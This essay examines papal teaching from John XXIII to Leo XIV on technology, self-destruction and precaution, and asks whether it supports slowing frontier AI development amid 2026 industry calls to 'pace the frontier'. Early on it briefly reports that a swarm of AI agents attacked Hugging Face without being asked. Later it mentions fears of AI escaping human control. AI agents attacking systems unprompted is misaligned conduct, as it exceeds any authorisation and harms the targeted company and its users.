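# Religious Traditions on the Pace of AI Development, and the Catholic Call to Protect Humankind from Self-Destruction

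## How religious bodies speak on technology, and what the question of pace is

Churches, rabbis, Muslim jurists, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders have all commented on artificial intelligence (AI), and some have taken a position on how fast people should build it. The Catholic position is the fullest. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a letter to the whole Church, to AI in May 2026 (*Magnifica Humanitas*), following decades of papal warnings that technical power can outrun moral growth. Benedict XVI gave the starkest of these in 2009, when he wrote that the Church must above all protect mankind from self-destruction. Believers disagree about whether that duty calls for slower AI. Following their disagreement requires knowing exactly what a speaker wants slowed and on whose behalf he or she is speaking, both of which press coverage tends to blur.

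### The calls of 2026

Pace became a public question largely because people inside the industry raised it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They feared that AI systems able to do such research would improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. In September one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being asked to. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI,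 agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters two days after the essay that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in". OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back some work. On 30 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* ("Two AI giants call on the same day for slower AI development") (2026). Amodei announced the same day that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Releases continued, and within days *AI #197* (thezvi,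 2026), a weekly review, was assessing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

People in the AI industry have asked for less than the word "slowdown" suggests. The July signatories want the means to slow down later if necessary; The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law instead, summarised in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, under which the government could temporarily halt work on a model too powerful to contain, and developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train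 new ones. On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would move as safety techniques mature.

Critics doubted the executives who raised concerns about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether an industry should police itself. Trump and his allies called the executives' worries overblown or self-serving. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed the president's refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China. The companies can point to a sacrifice they have made. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a field where US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, but that is his own estimate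 of his company's sacrifice, and he announced it two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading.

### What people mean by slowing AI

A demand to "slow down AI" may mean that the capabilities of frontier systems should grow more slowly. The obvious way to achieve this is to limit what goes into training, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes these limits from a rule that companies test finished models for longer before releasing them. A release delay is not pacing on this account, because capabilities keep growing inside the company while the public waits. It may still be a good rule, but it addresses a different concern.

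The same words may concern adoption, meaning how quickly schools, hospitals, courts, employers and churches take up existing systems. Here people worry about lost jobs, children who confide in chatbots, or decisions that no official can explain, and different people have the power to act. A school board can keep chatbots out of its classrooms without influencing what a laboratory trains next. Even if a government halted all frontier training, it could still face years of upheaval from the models already on sale.

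Some religious statements address particular uses of AI, especially weapons. In 2024, Pope Francis asked G7 leaders to work towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Someone can support that ban and still want AI for medicine as soon as possible, so his request does not imply a wish to slow AI in general.

Most of the dispute among religious bodies is about the building of frontier systems, or ought to be, and on that subject positions fall into five stances:

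- Speed up: build faster, because the benefits are urgent or because a rival will otherwise get there first.
- Guide use and say nothing of speed: set moral principles for how people design and use AI, and leave the rate of progress alone.
- Slow down where safeguards lag: let development go on, but no faster than safety work, law and oversight can follow.
- Pause: stop frontier development everywhere for a limited time.
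- Prohibit superintelligence until conditions are met: ban the building of AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and keep the ban until someone has shown that the stated conditions hold.

Trump wants to speed up AI development. The *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Pontifical Academy for Life signed with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020, does not address speed. A company could honour all six of its principles, which include transparency and impartiality, at any rate of progress. Amodei and Altman want to slow down where safeguards lag. The July signatories ask for the means to slow down but leave open when to use them. The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of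 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The institute also organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

The borders between these stances are not always sharp. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Amodei's six-week delay a pause, although Amodei's essay rejects pausing by name. A company that postpones its own training until its safeguards reach a higher standard is slowing down where safeguards lag, whereas advocates of a pause want every developer to stop, including those who think their safeguards are fine. Prohibition, unlike a pause, has no end date, and its target is narrower, so its supporters can welcome rapid progress in AI for drug discovery.

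Silence about the pace of AI is the hardest thing to interpret. A bishop who sets out principles for using AI without mentioning its pace has neither endorsed nor opposed the current pace. Alarm about AI does not reliably indicate support for slowing it. In a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished, Tim Higgins described a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, Joseph Hutchinson, who told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and connected its powers of surveillance with the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation. Asked about policy, Hutchinson agreed with Trump that America should not slow down and risk letting China get ahead.

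### Who can speak for a tradition

In September 2026 the Catholic agency OSV News said in a headline that the appeals for a slowdown were worth heeding and credited the Church with helping to shape the discussion. *Experts* (Christian, 2026), the article under that headline, quotes two people in support. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs a firm that makes a Catholic question-answering service, called the appeals "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, said that the judgement of those closest to the technology deserves great respect. Both are well informed, but neither can commit the Catholic Church to anything, and a reader who skims the headline could easily think the Church had backed a slowdown that week.

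Religious statements therefore need to be ranked by authority. The ranking below is based on how far a statement commits people other than the person who made it, from most to least.

| Kind of statement | Who makes it | Whom it commits |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | A pope | The Catholic Church as a teaching body |
| Note from a Vatican department | Senior Vatican officials, normally with the pope's approval | The same Church, with less weight |
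| Papal speech or press remark | A pope | The Church only lightly, unless he repeats the point often |
| Denominational resolution | Delegates to a church's assembly | The denomination in public, often not its congregations |
| Legal ruling | A Muslim jurist, a rabbi or another religious scholar | Those who accept that scholar's authority |
| Agency statement | A policy office or an association of churches | The agency, and its member bodies loosely |
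| Individual signature on a letter | One believer, however eminent | That person |

The ranking is rough when it compares statements from different religions. A senior Shia jurist's ruling probably carries more authority for the Muslims who follow him than any resolution does for a Baptist, and the resolution ranks higher only because an assembly voted for it on behalf of a whole denomination. Authority also differs from influence, since a statement signed by a famous rabbi may reach more people in a day than a Vatican note does in a year.

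The differences among the Catholic rows rest on written doctrine. The term "magisterium" means both the teaching authority of the pope and bishops and the body of teaching they have issued. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a document of the Second Vatican Council, states that Catholics owe a religious assent to a pope's authentic teaching even when he does not claim to speak infallibly. It adds that the type of document, how often he repeats the point and his manner of speaking show how firmly he means it. By type of document, an encyclical ranks high, a pope's answer to a journalist on an aeroplane ranks low, and a note from a Vatican department falls in between. Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, the note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, so it shares in his ordinary teaching, but he did not address it to the whole Church in his own name.

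Even in an encyclical, some statements bind Catholics more strongly than others. Popes combine principles, such as human dignity, with practical judgements about the world, and the Vatican's doctrinal office conceded in 1990 that official documents can have deficiencies where they deal with matters of prudence. The pace of AI is mostly a matter of prudence. A Catholic who denied that morality sets any limit to technology would be at odds with the magisterium, but one who accepts the limit has much more room to argue that slowing frontier training this year would do more harm than good.

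Even so, a pope can promote a position in ways that most other religious leaders lack the means to. Canon law gives him full and immediate authority over the entire Church, and he appoints most of its bishops. He also heads the Holy See, which has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and an observer's seat at the United Nations. When he takes a position on AI, his diplomats can present it to governments. Bishops and Catholic universities can teach from the text, and his successors inherit it. He cannot make Catholic engineers or legislators act on it.

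Islam has no office like the papacy. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a question of religious law, and another scholar may answer differently. The Grand Imam of al-Azhar in Cairo has great prestige among Sunni Muslims but no jurisdiction over Sunnis elsewhere. Most Shia Muslims choose which of several senior jurists to follow. The Aga Khan comes closest to a pope, since he can speak with binding authority for the Nizari Ismailis, a Shia community of millions, but he has no such authority over other Muslims. In Judaism, the weight of a rabbi's legal opinion depends on the rabbi's reputation. Israel's chief rabbis have legal power over Jewish marriage in Israel, but they do not speak for Reform Jews in New York. The Dalai Lama is the most widely known living Buddhist, but the monastic orders of Thailand and Sri Lanka owe him no obedience. Hindus have no central office, only the heads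 of many monastic orders and lineages of teachers.

Protestant bodies fall in between, to varying degrees. Delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention pass resolutions every year, but local congregations don't have to follow them. Higgins's column mentions a policy statement on AI from the National Association of Evangelicals, which gives that association's position, and a summit that the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held in August 2026, which is not a statement of position. Joint letters also need careful reading. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, alongside labour organisations and the campaign group Pause AI. Despite their broad names, the two religious bodies each commit only themselves. Comparing "the Catholic view" of AI with "the Muslim view" or "the Hindu view" therefore means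 comparing one institution's teaching with a range of opinions. The lack of a single Muslim or Hindu position on pace does not mean that Muslims or Hindus care less about it.

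## Papal teaching on technology and caution before AI

Popes warned about technology for decades before any of them mentioned AI. Their warnings about nuclear weapons, pollution, embryo research and genetically modified crops are part of Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and conciliar teaching on society, economy and politics that began with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Leo XIV builds on these warnings in *Magnifica Humanitas*. What each pope originally meant matters because a warning about one danger does not automatically apply to another.

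The popes see a gap between people's technical power and their moral growth. People could close it by becoming more responsible or by letting their power grow more slowly. Except on weapons, popes before Francis mostly asked for more responsibility. Francis also asked people to slow down, and he described when to halt a project whose dangers are not yet proven.

### From nuclear weapons to the environment

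John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. He asked governments to end the arms race and give up a technology altogether by banning nuclear weapons. He wanted them to cut their stockpiles at the same time and check on one another. In *Laudato Si’* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, Francis took John XXIII's letter as a precedent for addressing everyone on the planet, Catholic or not, about a danger to them all.

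The Second Vatican Council's *Gaudium et Spes* (1965) said that humanity's enlarged power now threatened to destroy the human race, and it condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. It also called human achievements a sign of God's grace, so it did not treat power itself as the problem. Paul VI addressed the UN General Assembly in October 1965. According to the UN record, the Assembly's president welcomed him by recalling John XXIII's appeals for peace in "this bewildering atomic age". Paul VI told the delegates that the danger came from human beings, not from progress or science, because people hold ever more powerful instruments that can serve for ruin as well as for great achievements.

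Five years later he applied the same reasoning to the environment. On 16 November 1970 he gave a speech in Rome to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency that works against hunger, which the Vatican published as *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO on the 25th Anniversary* (1970). He warned that people were applying new techniques at an accelerating rate, with dangerous effects on the balance of nature, and raised the prospect of an "ecological catastrophe". He said humanity had taken millennia to learn to dominate the earth and must now learn to control that domination. Francis later quoted the speech's central warning that the most extraordinary scientific advances and the most astonishing economic growth "will definitively turn against man" unless real social and moral progress goes with them.

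Paul VI was speaking to officials trying to feed people with better seeds, fertilisers and machines. He praised their work and did not ask them to hold any of it back. He asked for a radical change in how humanity behaves, so that moral progress could catch up with technical progress. In *La crisi ecologica. Un problema di coscienza e di cultura* (1970), an article for the Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*, Sorge noted that the pope had gone to the FAO in person and used a solemn official occasion to put the matter before the public and those in power. The article's title, which calls the ecological crisis a problem of conscience and culture, fairly describes how Paul VI saw it. In a 1971 apostolic letter, the pope added that by exploiting nature carelessly humanity risked destroying it "and becoming in turn a victim of this degradation".

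John Paul II addressed the fear of self-destruction most directly in his first encyclical, *Redemptor Hominis* (1979). In section 15, "What modern man is afraid of", he wrote that people feel threatened by what they make, and more by the work of their intellect than by the work of their hands. He thought that only part of what people produce may turn against them, the part containing a special share of human genius. People fear that this part could become the instrument of a self-destruction beyond any catastrophe in recorded history. He then restated Paul VI's condition as a requirement that morals and ethics develop in proportion to technology, and he wrote that they had so far lagged behind. Section 16, "Progress or threat", accordingly puts ethics above technology and persons above things.

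By 1979, popes had already written about human self-destruction, the products of the intellect as its possible cause, and moral growth that fails to keep up with technology. They had not said what to do while ethics lagged behind. If ethics should develop in proportion to technology, a lag of another fifty years would be a reason to hold technology back until ethics catches up, but neither Paul VI nor John Paul II drew that conclusion in these texts.

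### Benedict XVI on protecting mankind from self-destruction

Benedict XVI wrote the best-known papal sentence on the subject in his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009): "She [the Church] must above all protect mankind from self-destruction." It appears in section 51, the last of four sections on the natural environment in the fourth chapter. Just before it, Benedict writes that the Church has a responsibility towards creation, which she must assert in public, and that she must defend earth, water and air as gifts that belong to everyone. The encyclical's main subject is the economic and human development of peoples, and Benedict signed it in June 2009, during the financial crisis. In an address of 8 July, published by the Holy See (2009), he linked it to *Populorum Progressio*, Paul VI's 1967 encyclical on development.

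In his next sentence, Benedict calls for "a human ecology, correctly understood". John Paul II had already used the term "human ecology", which means that human beings, like forests and rivers, have a given nature and need certain conditions to flourish, some of them moral. Benedict argues that the way people treat the environment affects the way they treat one another, and vice versa. In his view, virtues depend on each other, so a society that loses one puts the rest at risk. If a society makes conception and birth artificial, sacrifices embryos to research and fails to respect natural death, he argues, its conscience loses the idea of a human ecology and, with it, that of an environmental ecology. He calls it contradictory to insist that future generations respect nature when laws and schools do not help them to respect themselves.

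Self-destruction in section 51 therefore has a broad meaning. It is partly physical, since Benedict has just mentioned desertification, hoarded water and the resources squandered in war. But it is mostly moral, because people stop recognising what they owe to human life, including their own. The section does not discuss machines that escape control, so presenting the sentence as a forecast of dangerous AI takes it out of context. Benedict XVI (2009) returned to the theme in a December 2009 message on peace, describing the neglect and misuse of the earth as no less troubling than war and terrorism.

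The sentence still has some bearing on other dangers. With "above all", Benedict ranks protecting humanity above protecting earth, air and water, and he gives no reason to think this ranking depends on the source of the danger. If the Church has a duty to prevent humanity from destroying itself by one means, that duty would seem to cover other means too. Benedict's sentence does not help determine whether AI is such a means, which is a question of fact.

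Francis had already placed Benedict's sentence in a wider context by 2015. In section 79 of *Laudato Si’* he describes a universe that is open and still developing. People are free to use their intelligence to improve things, or to add "new ills, new causes of suffering and real setbacks". Human freedom can lead to growth and love, or towards "decadence and mutual destruction". He then quotes Benedict. The passage is about what intelligent creatures do with their freedom and does not mention embryos, schools or laws, so it is much closer to the question of AI than Benedict's original. A reader applying the sentence to AI would do better to cite Francis's use of it.

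### Technology as a human good and a temptation

In section 14 of *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict describes two opposite mistakes about technology. Some people entrust the whole process of development to technology, leaving it without direction. Others regard development as "radically anti-human" and end up rejecting scientific discoveries that could help everyone if used well. People who idealise technical progress and people who dream of returning to humanity's original natural state both see no need to judge progress, because they have already decided whether it is good. Benedict objects that both views detach progress from moral evaluation "and hence from our responsibility".

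He criticizes the second group sharply, writing that the idea of a world without development "indicates a lack of trust in man and ..." and that it is a serious mistake to underestimate people's ability to control development when it goes wrong. This would count against a Catholic who opposed AI as such or thought that nobody could ever direct it, but not against one who wants it to go slower, since slowing development in order to direct it is a way of exercising the control that Benedict believed in. His position is also compatible with bans on particular uses of a technology. John XXIII, for example, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but did not oppose the science behind them.

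The encyclical's last chapter, sections 68 to 77, explains what Benedict thought technology was for and how it goes wrong. He begins by praising technology as "a profoundly human reality" (section 69) that reduces risks, saves labour and improves the conditions of life. He presents it as a response to God's command in Genesis to till and keep the earth. In his view, people express themselves in what they build, so "technology is never merely technology".

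The temptation comes from the same source, since a person who can make so much may come to think that he made himself. In section 68 Benedict compares the belief that humanity can re-create itself through the "wonders" of technology with the belief that an economy can live on the "wonders" of finance. Readers in 2009, soon after the 2008 financial crisis, would have felt the force of that comparison. Benedict explains in section 70 that people get absorbed in how to do things and stop asking why. Efficiency and usefulness become their only tests, until they treat whatever is possible as true. Technology has then become an ideology, and people judge everything by its standards without noticing.

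He then follows this habit of mind through several fields. He says experts treat the development of poor countries as financial engineering, and the know-how benefits those who already have it (section 71). Diplomats may treat peace as a technical product (section 72). He rejects the claim that the mass media are neutral (section 73). He calls bioethics a crucial battleground and names in vitro fertilisation, embryo research, cloning and human hybrids as the clearest expression of technology's supremacy (sections 74 and 75). At the end of the chapter, he objects to psychology that reduces the soul to the psyche (section 76) and says that all knowledge contains something that matter alone cannot explain (section 77).

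Despite this alarm, his remedies are almost entirely moral and educational. He wants people to form their consciences and make responsible decisions, and he says that development is impossible without "upright men and women". He does call for a world political authority (section 67) to manage the economy, disarmament, migration and the environment. But he proposes no test that a technology should pass before people use it, and he says little about speed. He also writes in section 9 that the Church "does not have technical solutions to offer".

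### Francis and the technocratic paradigm

Francis adopted this analysis six years later and made it more political. He calls the problem the technocratic paradigm, meaning that efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. Benedict had already used the word "technocratic" and credited Paul VI with an earlier warning against "technocratic ideology". Francis gave the idea its own chapter in *Laudato Si’* and set it out in sections 102 to 114.

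Like Benedict, Francis starts with gratitude. He lists steam engines, railways, modern medicine and the digital revolution, and quotes John Paul II, who told scientists at Hiroshima in 1981 that science and technology are "wonderful products of a God-given human creativity". Two sections later, Francis names the atomic bombs and the technology that totalitarian regimes used to kill millions. He argues in section 104 that those with the knowledge, and especially the money, to use such technology have gained "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity", and he calls it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to hold this power.

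Much of the theory comes from Romano Guardini, a twentieth-century German priest and philosopher on whom Francis had once begun a doctoral thesis. In *The End of the Modern World*, Guardini argued that modern people assume every increase in power is progress, but have not been "trained to use power well". They do not see power as a choice, because they justify each use of it by claiming that it is necessary for utility or security. Francis quotes Guardini on these points in section 105 and concludes that humanity stands "naked and exposed" before its own growing power, with some superficial mechanisms of control but no ethics or culture strong enough to set limits.

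In sections 106 to 110 Francis explains how a way of handling objects becomes a way of running a society. It starts in the laboratory or workshop, where people experiment on material they can control and reshape. There is nothing wrong with that, but people then carry the same attitude into everything else, and treat nature, workers or their own lives as formless material to manipulate. The economy comes to accept every technical advance that brings a profit, "without concern for its potentially negative impact on human beings". Specialization makes the problem worse because each specialist sees only a fragment of the whole. Eventually people who want to live by other goals find it hard to do without the technology, and even harder to use it without adopting its logic.

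Francis differs from his predecessors, at least in emphasis, by denying that technology is neutral. Benedict called technology, viewed in itself, "ambivalent". Francis says that technological products "are not neutral" (section 107), because they shape how people live, often along lines that suit powerful groups. Decisions that look purely technical are therefore decisions about what kind of society to build. If a tool already favours some ways of living over others, the important choice is whether and how to build it, which comes before teaching people to use it well. A Church that believes this has a reason to care about what happens before a product reaches the public, and about whether anyone outside the company has time to object.

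Francis describes the paradigm too broadly to help a legislator decide which technology to restrain first. It covers pollution, financial speculation, drab apartment blocks and the loss of wonder. He does leave people some freedom, insisting in section 112 that they can "limit and direct technology" and giving the example of small producers who form cooperatives and adopt less polluting methods.

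Francis returned to the theme in October 2023 with *Laudate Deum*, a shorter letter on the climate, and this time he mentioned AI. He wrote that AI and other recent innovations start from the idea of a human being without limits, whose abilities technology can expand for ever, and that the technocratic paradigm was now feeding monstrously upon itself. He also wrote that people had become highly dangerous beings, able to threaten their own survival. Francis proposed no policy on AI in the letter, but he did apply his 2015 critique of the technocratic paradigm to AI himself, before he approved the Vatican's fuller note on the subject.

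### What Francis meant by slowing down

In section 18 of *Laudato Si’*, Francis describes a speeding up of life and work that he calls "rapidification". He objects that human activity now changes far faster than biological evolution, and that the goals of this change "are not necessarily geared to the common good". He calls change itself desirable, but says it becomes a source of anxiety when it harms the world and the quality of life of much of humanity.

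The words that advocates of slower AI are most likely to quote come from section 114, where Francis grants that no one wants to go back to the Stone Age, "but we do need to slow down". He wants people to slow down so that they can look at reality differently, keep the progress that is good and sustainable, and recover the values that "unrestrained delusions of grandeur" have swept away. Just before this, he complains that constant novelty makes people superficial and that it is hard to "pause and recover depth in life". He is describing a change in how a whole culture lives, and limiting the pace of laboratory research would be at most a small part of that change.

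In section 191, Francis writes that people who question growth are accused of "irrationally attempting to stand in the way of progress". He answers that producing and consuming more slowly can sometimes lead to another kind of progress, and that investing in sustainability can pay off in the medium term. In section 193 he asks people to think of containing growth, setting reasonable limits, "and even retracing our steps before it is too late". He wants richer parts of the world to accept lower growth so that other parts have the resources to grow.

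In these passages, Francis wants to slow production, consumption and the growth of wealthy economies. He does not ask scientists to discover less. In section 131 he writes that "human creativity cannot be suppressed", and that people with a gift for science should be as free to use it as artists are. The passages on slowness therefore support slower AI development less than their wording suggests. They do remove one objection to it, since a Catholic who accepts them can no longer assume that the faster course is the more progressive one. A positive argument for delay has to come from what Francis wrote about risk.

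### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle says that a threat of serious and irreversible harm justifies protective action before there is full proof. It entered Catholic teaching from environmental law. Section 469 of the *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*, a reference work that the Vatican's office for justice and peace issued in 2004, presents the principle as a guide for managing uncertainty when scientific data are scarce or contradictory. Authorities should make provisional decisions and change them when new facts emerge. Their measures should be proportionate to those they already take against other risks. They should compare the risks and benefits of every option, including not intervening, and decide openly while encouraging research.

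This is a moderate version. An official who followed it might restrict a chemical for three years and fund a study, or conclude that the restriction would do more harm than the chemical. Francis quotes the phrase about comparing risks and benefits in section 184 of *Laudato Si’*, but he writes something much stronger in section 186.

Section 186 begins with the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. The declaration states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against them. Francis goes further, writing that people should halt or modify a project if objective information suggests it may cause serious and irreversible damage, "even in the absence of indisputable proof". Normally, anyone who wants to stop a project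 must show that it is harmful. In these cases, he writes, the burden of proof is "effectively reversed", and the project's promoters must show, objectively and conclusively, that it will not seriously harm the environment or those who live in it.

His reason is more about fairness than science. The people whom a project may hurt are often poor, and their ability "to assemble incontrovertible evidence is limited". A village downstream of a mine, for example, may not be able to afford even one study, though the mining company could fund several. If the village must prove its case before anyone acts, it will usually lose, whether or not the river is safe. Reversing the burden of proof makes the side with the money and data pay for the research.

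Taken alone, the rule would be very hard to satisfy, because nobody can prove that a new medicine, dam or power station will never do serious harm. The *Compendium* acknowledges that science cannot quickly establish the absence of risk. Francis's text limits the rule in two ways. First, the rule applies only when objective information points to serious and irreversible damage, so vague unease is not enough. When that threshold is not met, section 184's comparison of risks and benefits would still apply. Second, in section 187 Francis denies that he opposes innovations that improve people's lives, and the possible outcomes he lists for a review include changing a project and considering alternatives as well as dropping it.

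In section 183 of *Laudato Si’*, Francis asks developers to assess environmental impact before they draw up their plans, and to keep the assessment free of economic and political pressure. He says local people should have a special place in the discussion. Section 185 lists questions that everyone should ask about a venture, including what it will accomplish, for whom, at what risk, and who will pay. Francis also wants a reassessment whenever significant new information emerges. These passages concern the environment, and Francis does not extend them to AI in the encyclical. Applying them to AI by analogy is reasonable where the harm would be grave and permanent.

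### A worked example: genetically modified crops

In *Laudato Si’*, Francis had to apply his own caution to a disputed technology. Sections 130 to 136 deal with new biological technologies and discuss genetically modified (GM) crops at greatest length. Scientists have altered the genes of these crops, for instance to make them resist insects or weedkillers. Catholics who distrusted GM crops might have hoped Francis would condemn them, while others saw the crops as a way to feed the hungry.

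He begins by declining to judge genetic modifications as a whole, because they "vary greatly among themselves" (section 133) and each kind needs its own assessment. The risk may lie more in applying a technique badly or excessively than in the technique itself. He points out that nature also causes mutations and that farmers have crossbred plants and animals for a very long time. The difference he sees is that natural change is slow and modern technology is fast, but he does not treat the speed as a reason to stop.

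In section 134, Francis says there is no conclusive proof that GM cereals harm human beings, and that in some regions they have brought economic growth that helped to solve problems. But he also finds "significant difficulties". In many places, after the crops arrive, a few owners end up with the productive land, while small farmers become temporary labourers or move to poor quarters of the cities. A few companies come to control the supply of seed and of whatever else the crops need. Seeds that produce infertile plants would make this worse, because farmers would have to buy new ones from large producers every year. Francis also says that the spread of the crops destroys complex ecosystems and reduces the diversity of production.

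Most of these harms come from ownership and market power, and he asks for remedies that address these causes. In section 129, he says that governments have the right and duty to protect small producers with "clear and firm measures", and that they must occasionally restrain richer and more powerful competitors. He bases this on the universal destination of goods, the Catholic principle that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, which he calls a golden rule of social conduct in section 93. In section 135, he asks for a broad scientific and social debate that includes farmers, consumers, officials, scientists, seed producers and people who live near fumigated fields. He wants all of them to have reliable information, because interested parties sometimes withhold part of it. He also wants more money for independent research across several disciplines, but he does not call for a ban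 or a moratorium.

Francis's response to genetically modified crops is milder than section 186 might suggest. Damage to ecosystems can be serious and irreversible, and he says a project can be halted without conclusive proof of harm. By that rule, he could have told seed companies to prove their crops safe or withdraw them. He probably didn't because section 186 is about a particular project with particular evidence against it, whereas genetic modification is a whole field with many products, some useful and some perhaps harmful. Anyone who wants to use section 186 to stop an entire field of technology has to explain why Francis did not use it to stop genetic modification.

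He asked for study and debate on genetically modified crops, but in the same encyclical he was firmer about fossil fuels. He wrote that a "very solid scientific consensus" showed a disturbing warming of the climate (section 23), and that the world needed to replace highly polluting fuels progressively and without delay (section 165). His demands followed the evidence of grave harm, which was much stronger for coal than for modified maize.

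Francis treats embryo research differently. In section 136 he agrees with ecological movements that demand limits on scientific research, but complains that some of them do not apply the same principles to human life. He does not ask for a comparison of risks and benefits or a debate among interested parties, because he holds that a human being's worth does not depend on stage of development. In his view, experiments on living embryos cross a moral boundary, so better data or a slower schedule would not make them acceptable. Catholics arguing about AI therefore have to establish which kind of wrong is at issue. If a use of AI violates human dignity in itself, the Church can reject it outright. If the concern is that AI might cause a disaster, or make a few companies too powerful, Francis's treatment of crops and fuels is the closer precedent, and how much caution a Catholic should ask for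 depends on the strength of the evidence of danger. He wrote in section 61 that on many concrete questions the Church "has no reason to offer a definitive opinion", and that honest debate among experts has to go on.

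## The Catholic position on AI: slow down where safeguards lag

The Vatican handles AI much as Francis handled biotechnology in *Laudato Si’*. It rejects lethal autonomous weapons outright, as he rejected experiments on embryos. For other uses of AI, it asks for rules, open debate and a fair sharing of the benefits, as he did for genetically modified crops. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV added some remarks about the speed of AI development. They have the authority of an encyclical, but he asked for less than some news reports suggested.

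### Three steps under Francis

Francis devoted his 2024 World Day of Peace message to AI. He wrote that nobody could presume in advance that AI would benefit humanity, and that it was not enough to trust its designers to behave responsibly. He therefore urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty to regulate "the development and use of artificial intelligence in its many forms". Because it would cover development, such a treaty could restrict what laboratories build as well as how AI is used, though Francis did not say what it should forbid. He hoped it would encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

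In June 2024 Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He called AI both exciting and fearsome, and told the leaders that politicians had to create the conditions for people to use it well. He repeated a point from his encyclicals, that politics directed to the common good need not stifle human creativity and can direct its energy "along new channels". He was asking the leaders to steer AI, and asked them to hold it back only in weapons.

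The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education then produced *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. Its 117 paragraphs cover topics including education, health care, work and war. In addressing AI, the departments also applied subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them well. According to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on the later encyclical, they wanted regulatory decisions to be made at several levels of society.

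In paragraph 101 the departments discuss existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They write that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers fear the technology could threaten entire regions or humanity itself. They conclude that this danger "demands serious attention" and connect it with the Second Vatican Council's teaching on modern war. In paragraph 102 they add that the more immediate concern is people with malicious intentions misusing AI, because past atrocities show what human beings do with power.

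A Catholic who dismisses existential risk from AI as science fiction therefore disagrees with a note that a pope approved, though ranking that risk below misuse follows the note. But the note treats existential risk more narrowly than many AI researchers do, who worry that a system nobody intended as a weapon could escape human control while pursuing some other aim. The note comes near this worry early on, where it reports that some people welcome the prospect of superintelligence and others fear it could eclipse the human person. It does not say how likely superintelligence is or whether anyone should try to build it.

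### The ban on autonomous weapons

The Holy See wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It has argued against them at the UN since 2014, when governments began formal discussions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, and in 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies had taken them into general use. At the first Geneva meeting, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative there, said that a machine could not replace a human being in decisions over life and death, even if it were programmed to obey the laws of war. The Holy See was one of the first few states to call for a ban, and in 2015 it gave the other delegations a paper arguing for one.

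The Holy See's main argument for a ban on autonomous weapons is that deciding to kill calls for a moral judgement that no machine can make. For this reason, Tomasi rejected even a hypothetical machine that followed the law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened and want revenge. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The Holy See can accept that possibility and still want the ban, because its main argument does not depend on how well the weapons work. It also makes practical arguments that evidence could weaken, including that states may go to war more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that the weapons may spread to terrorists.

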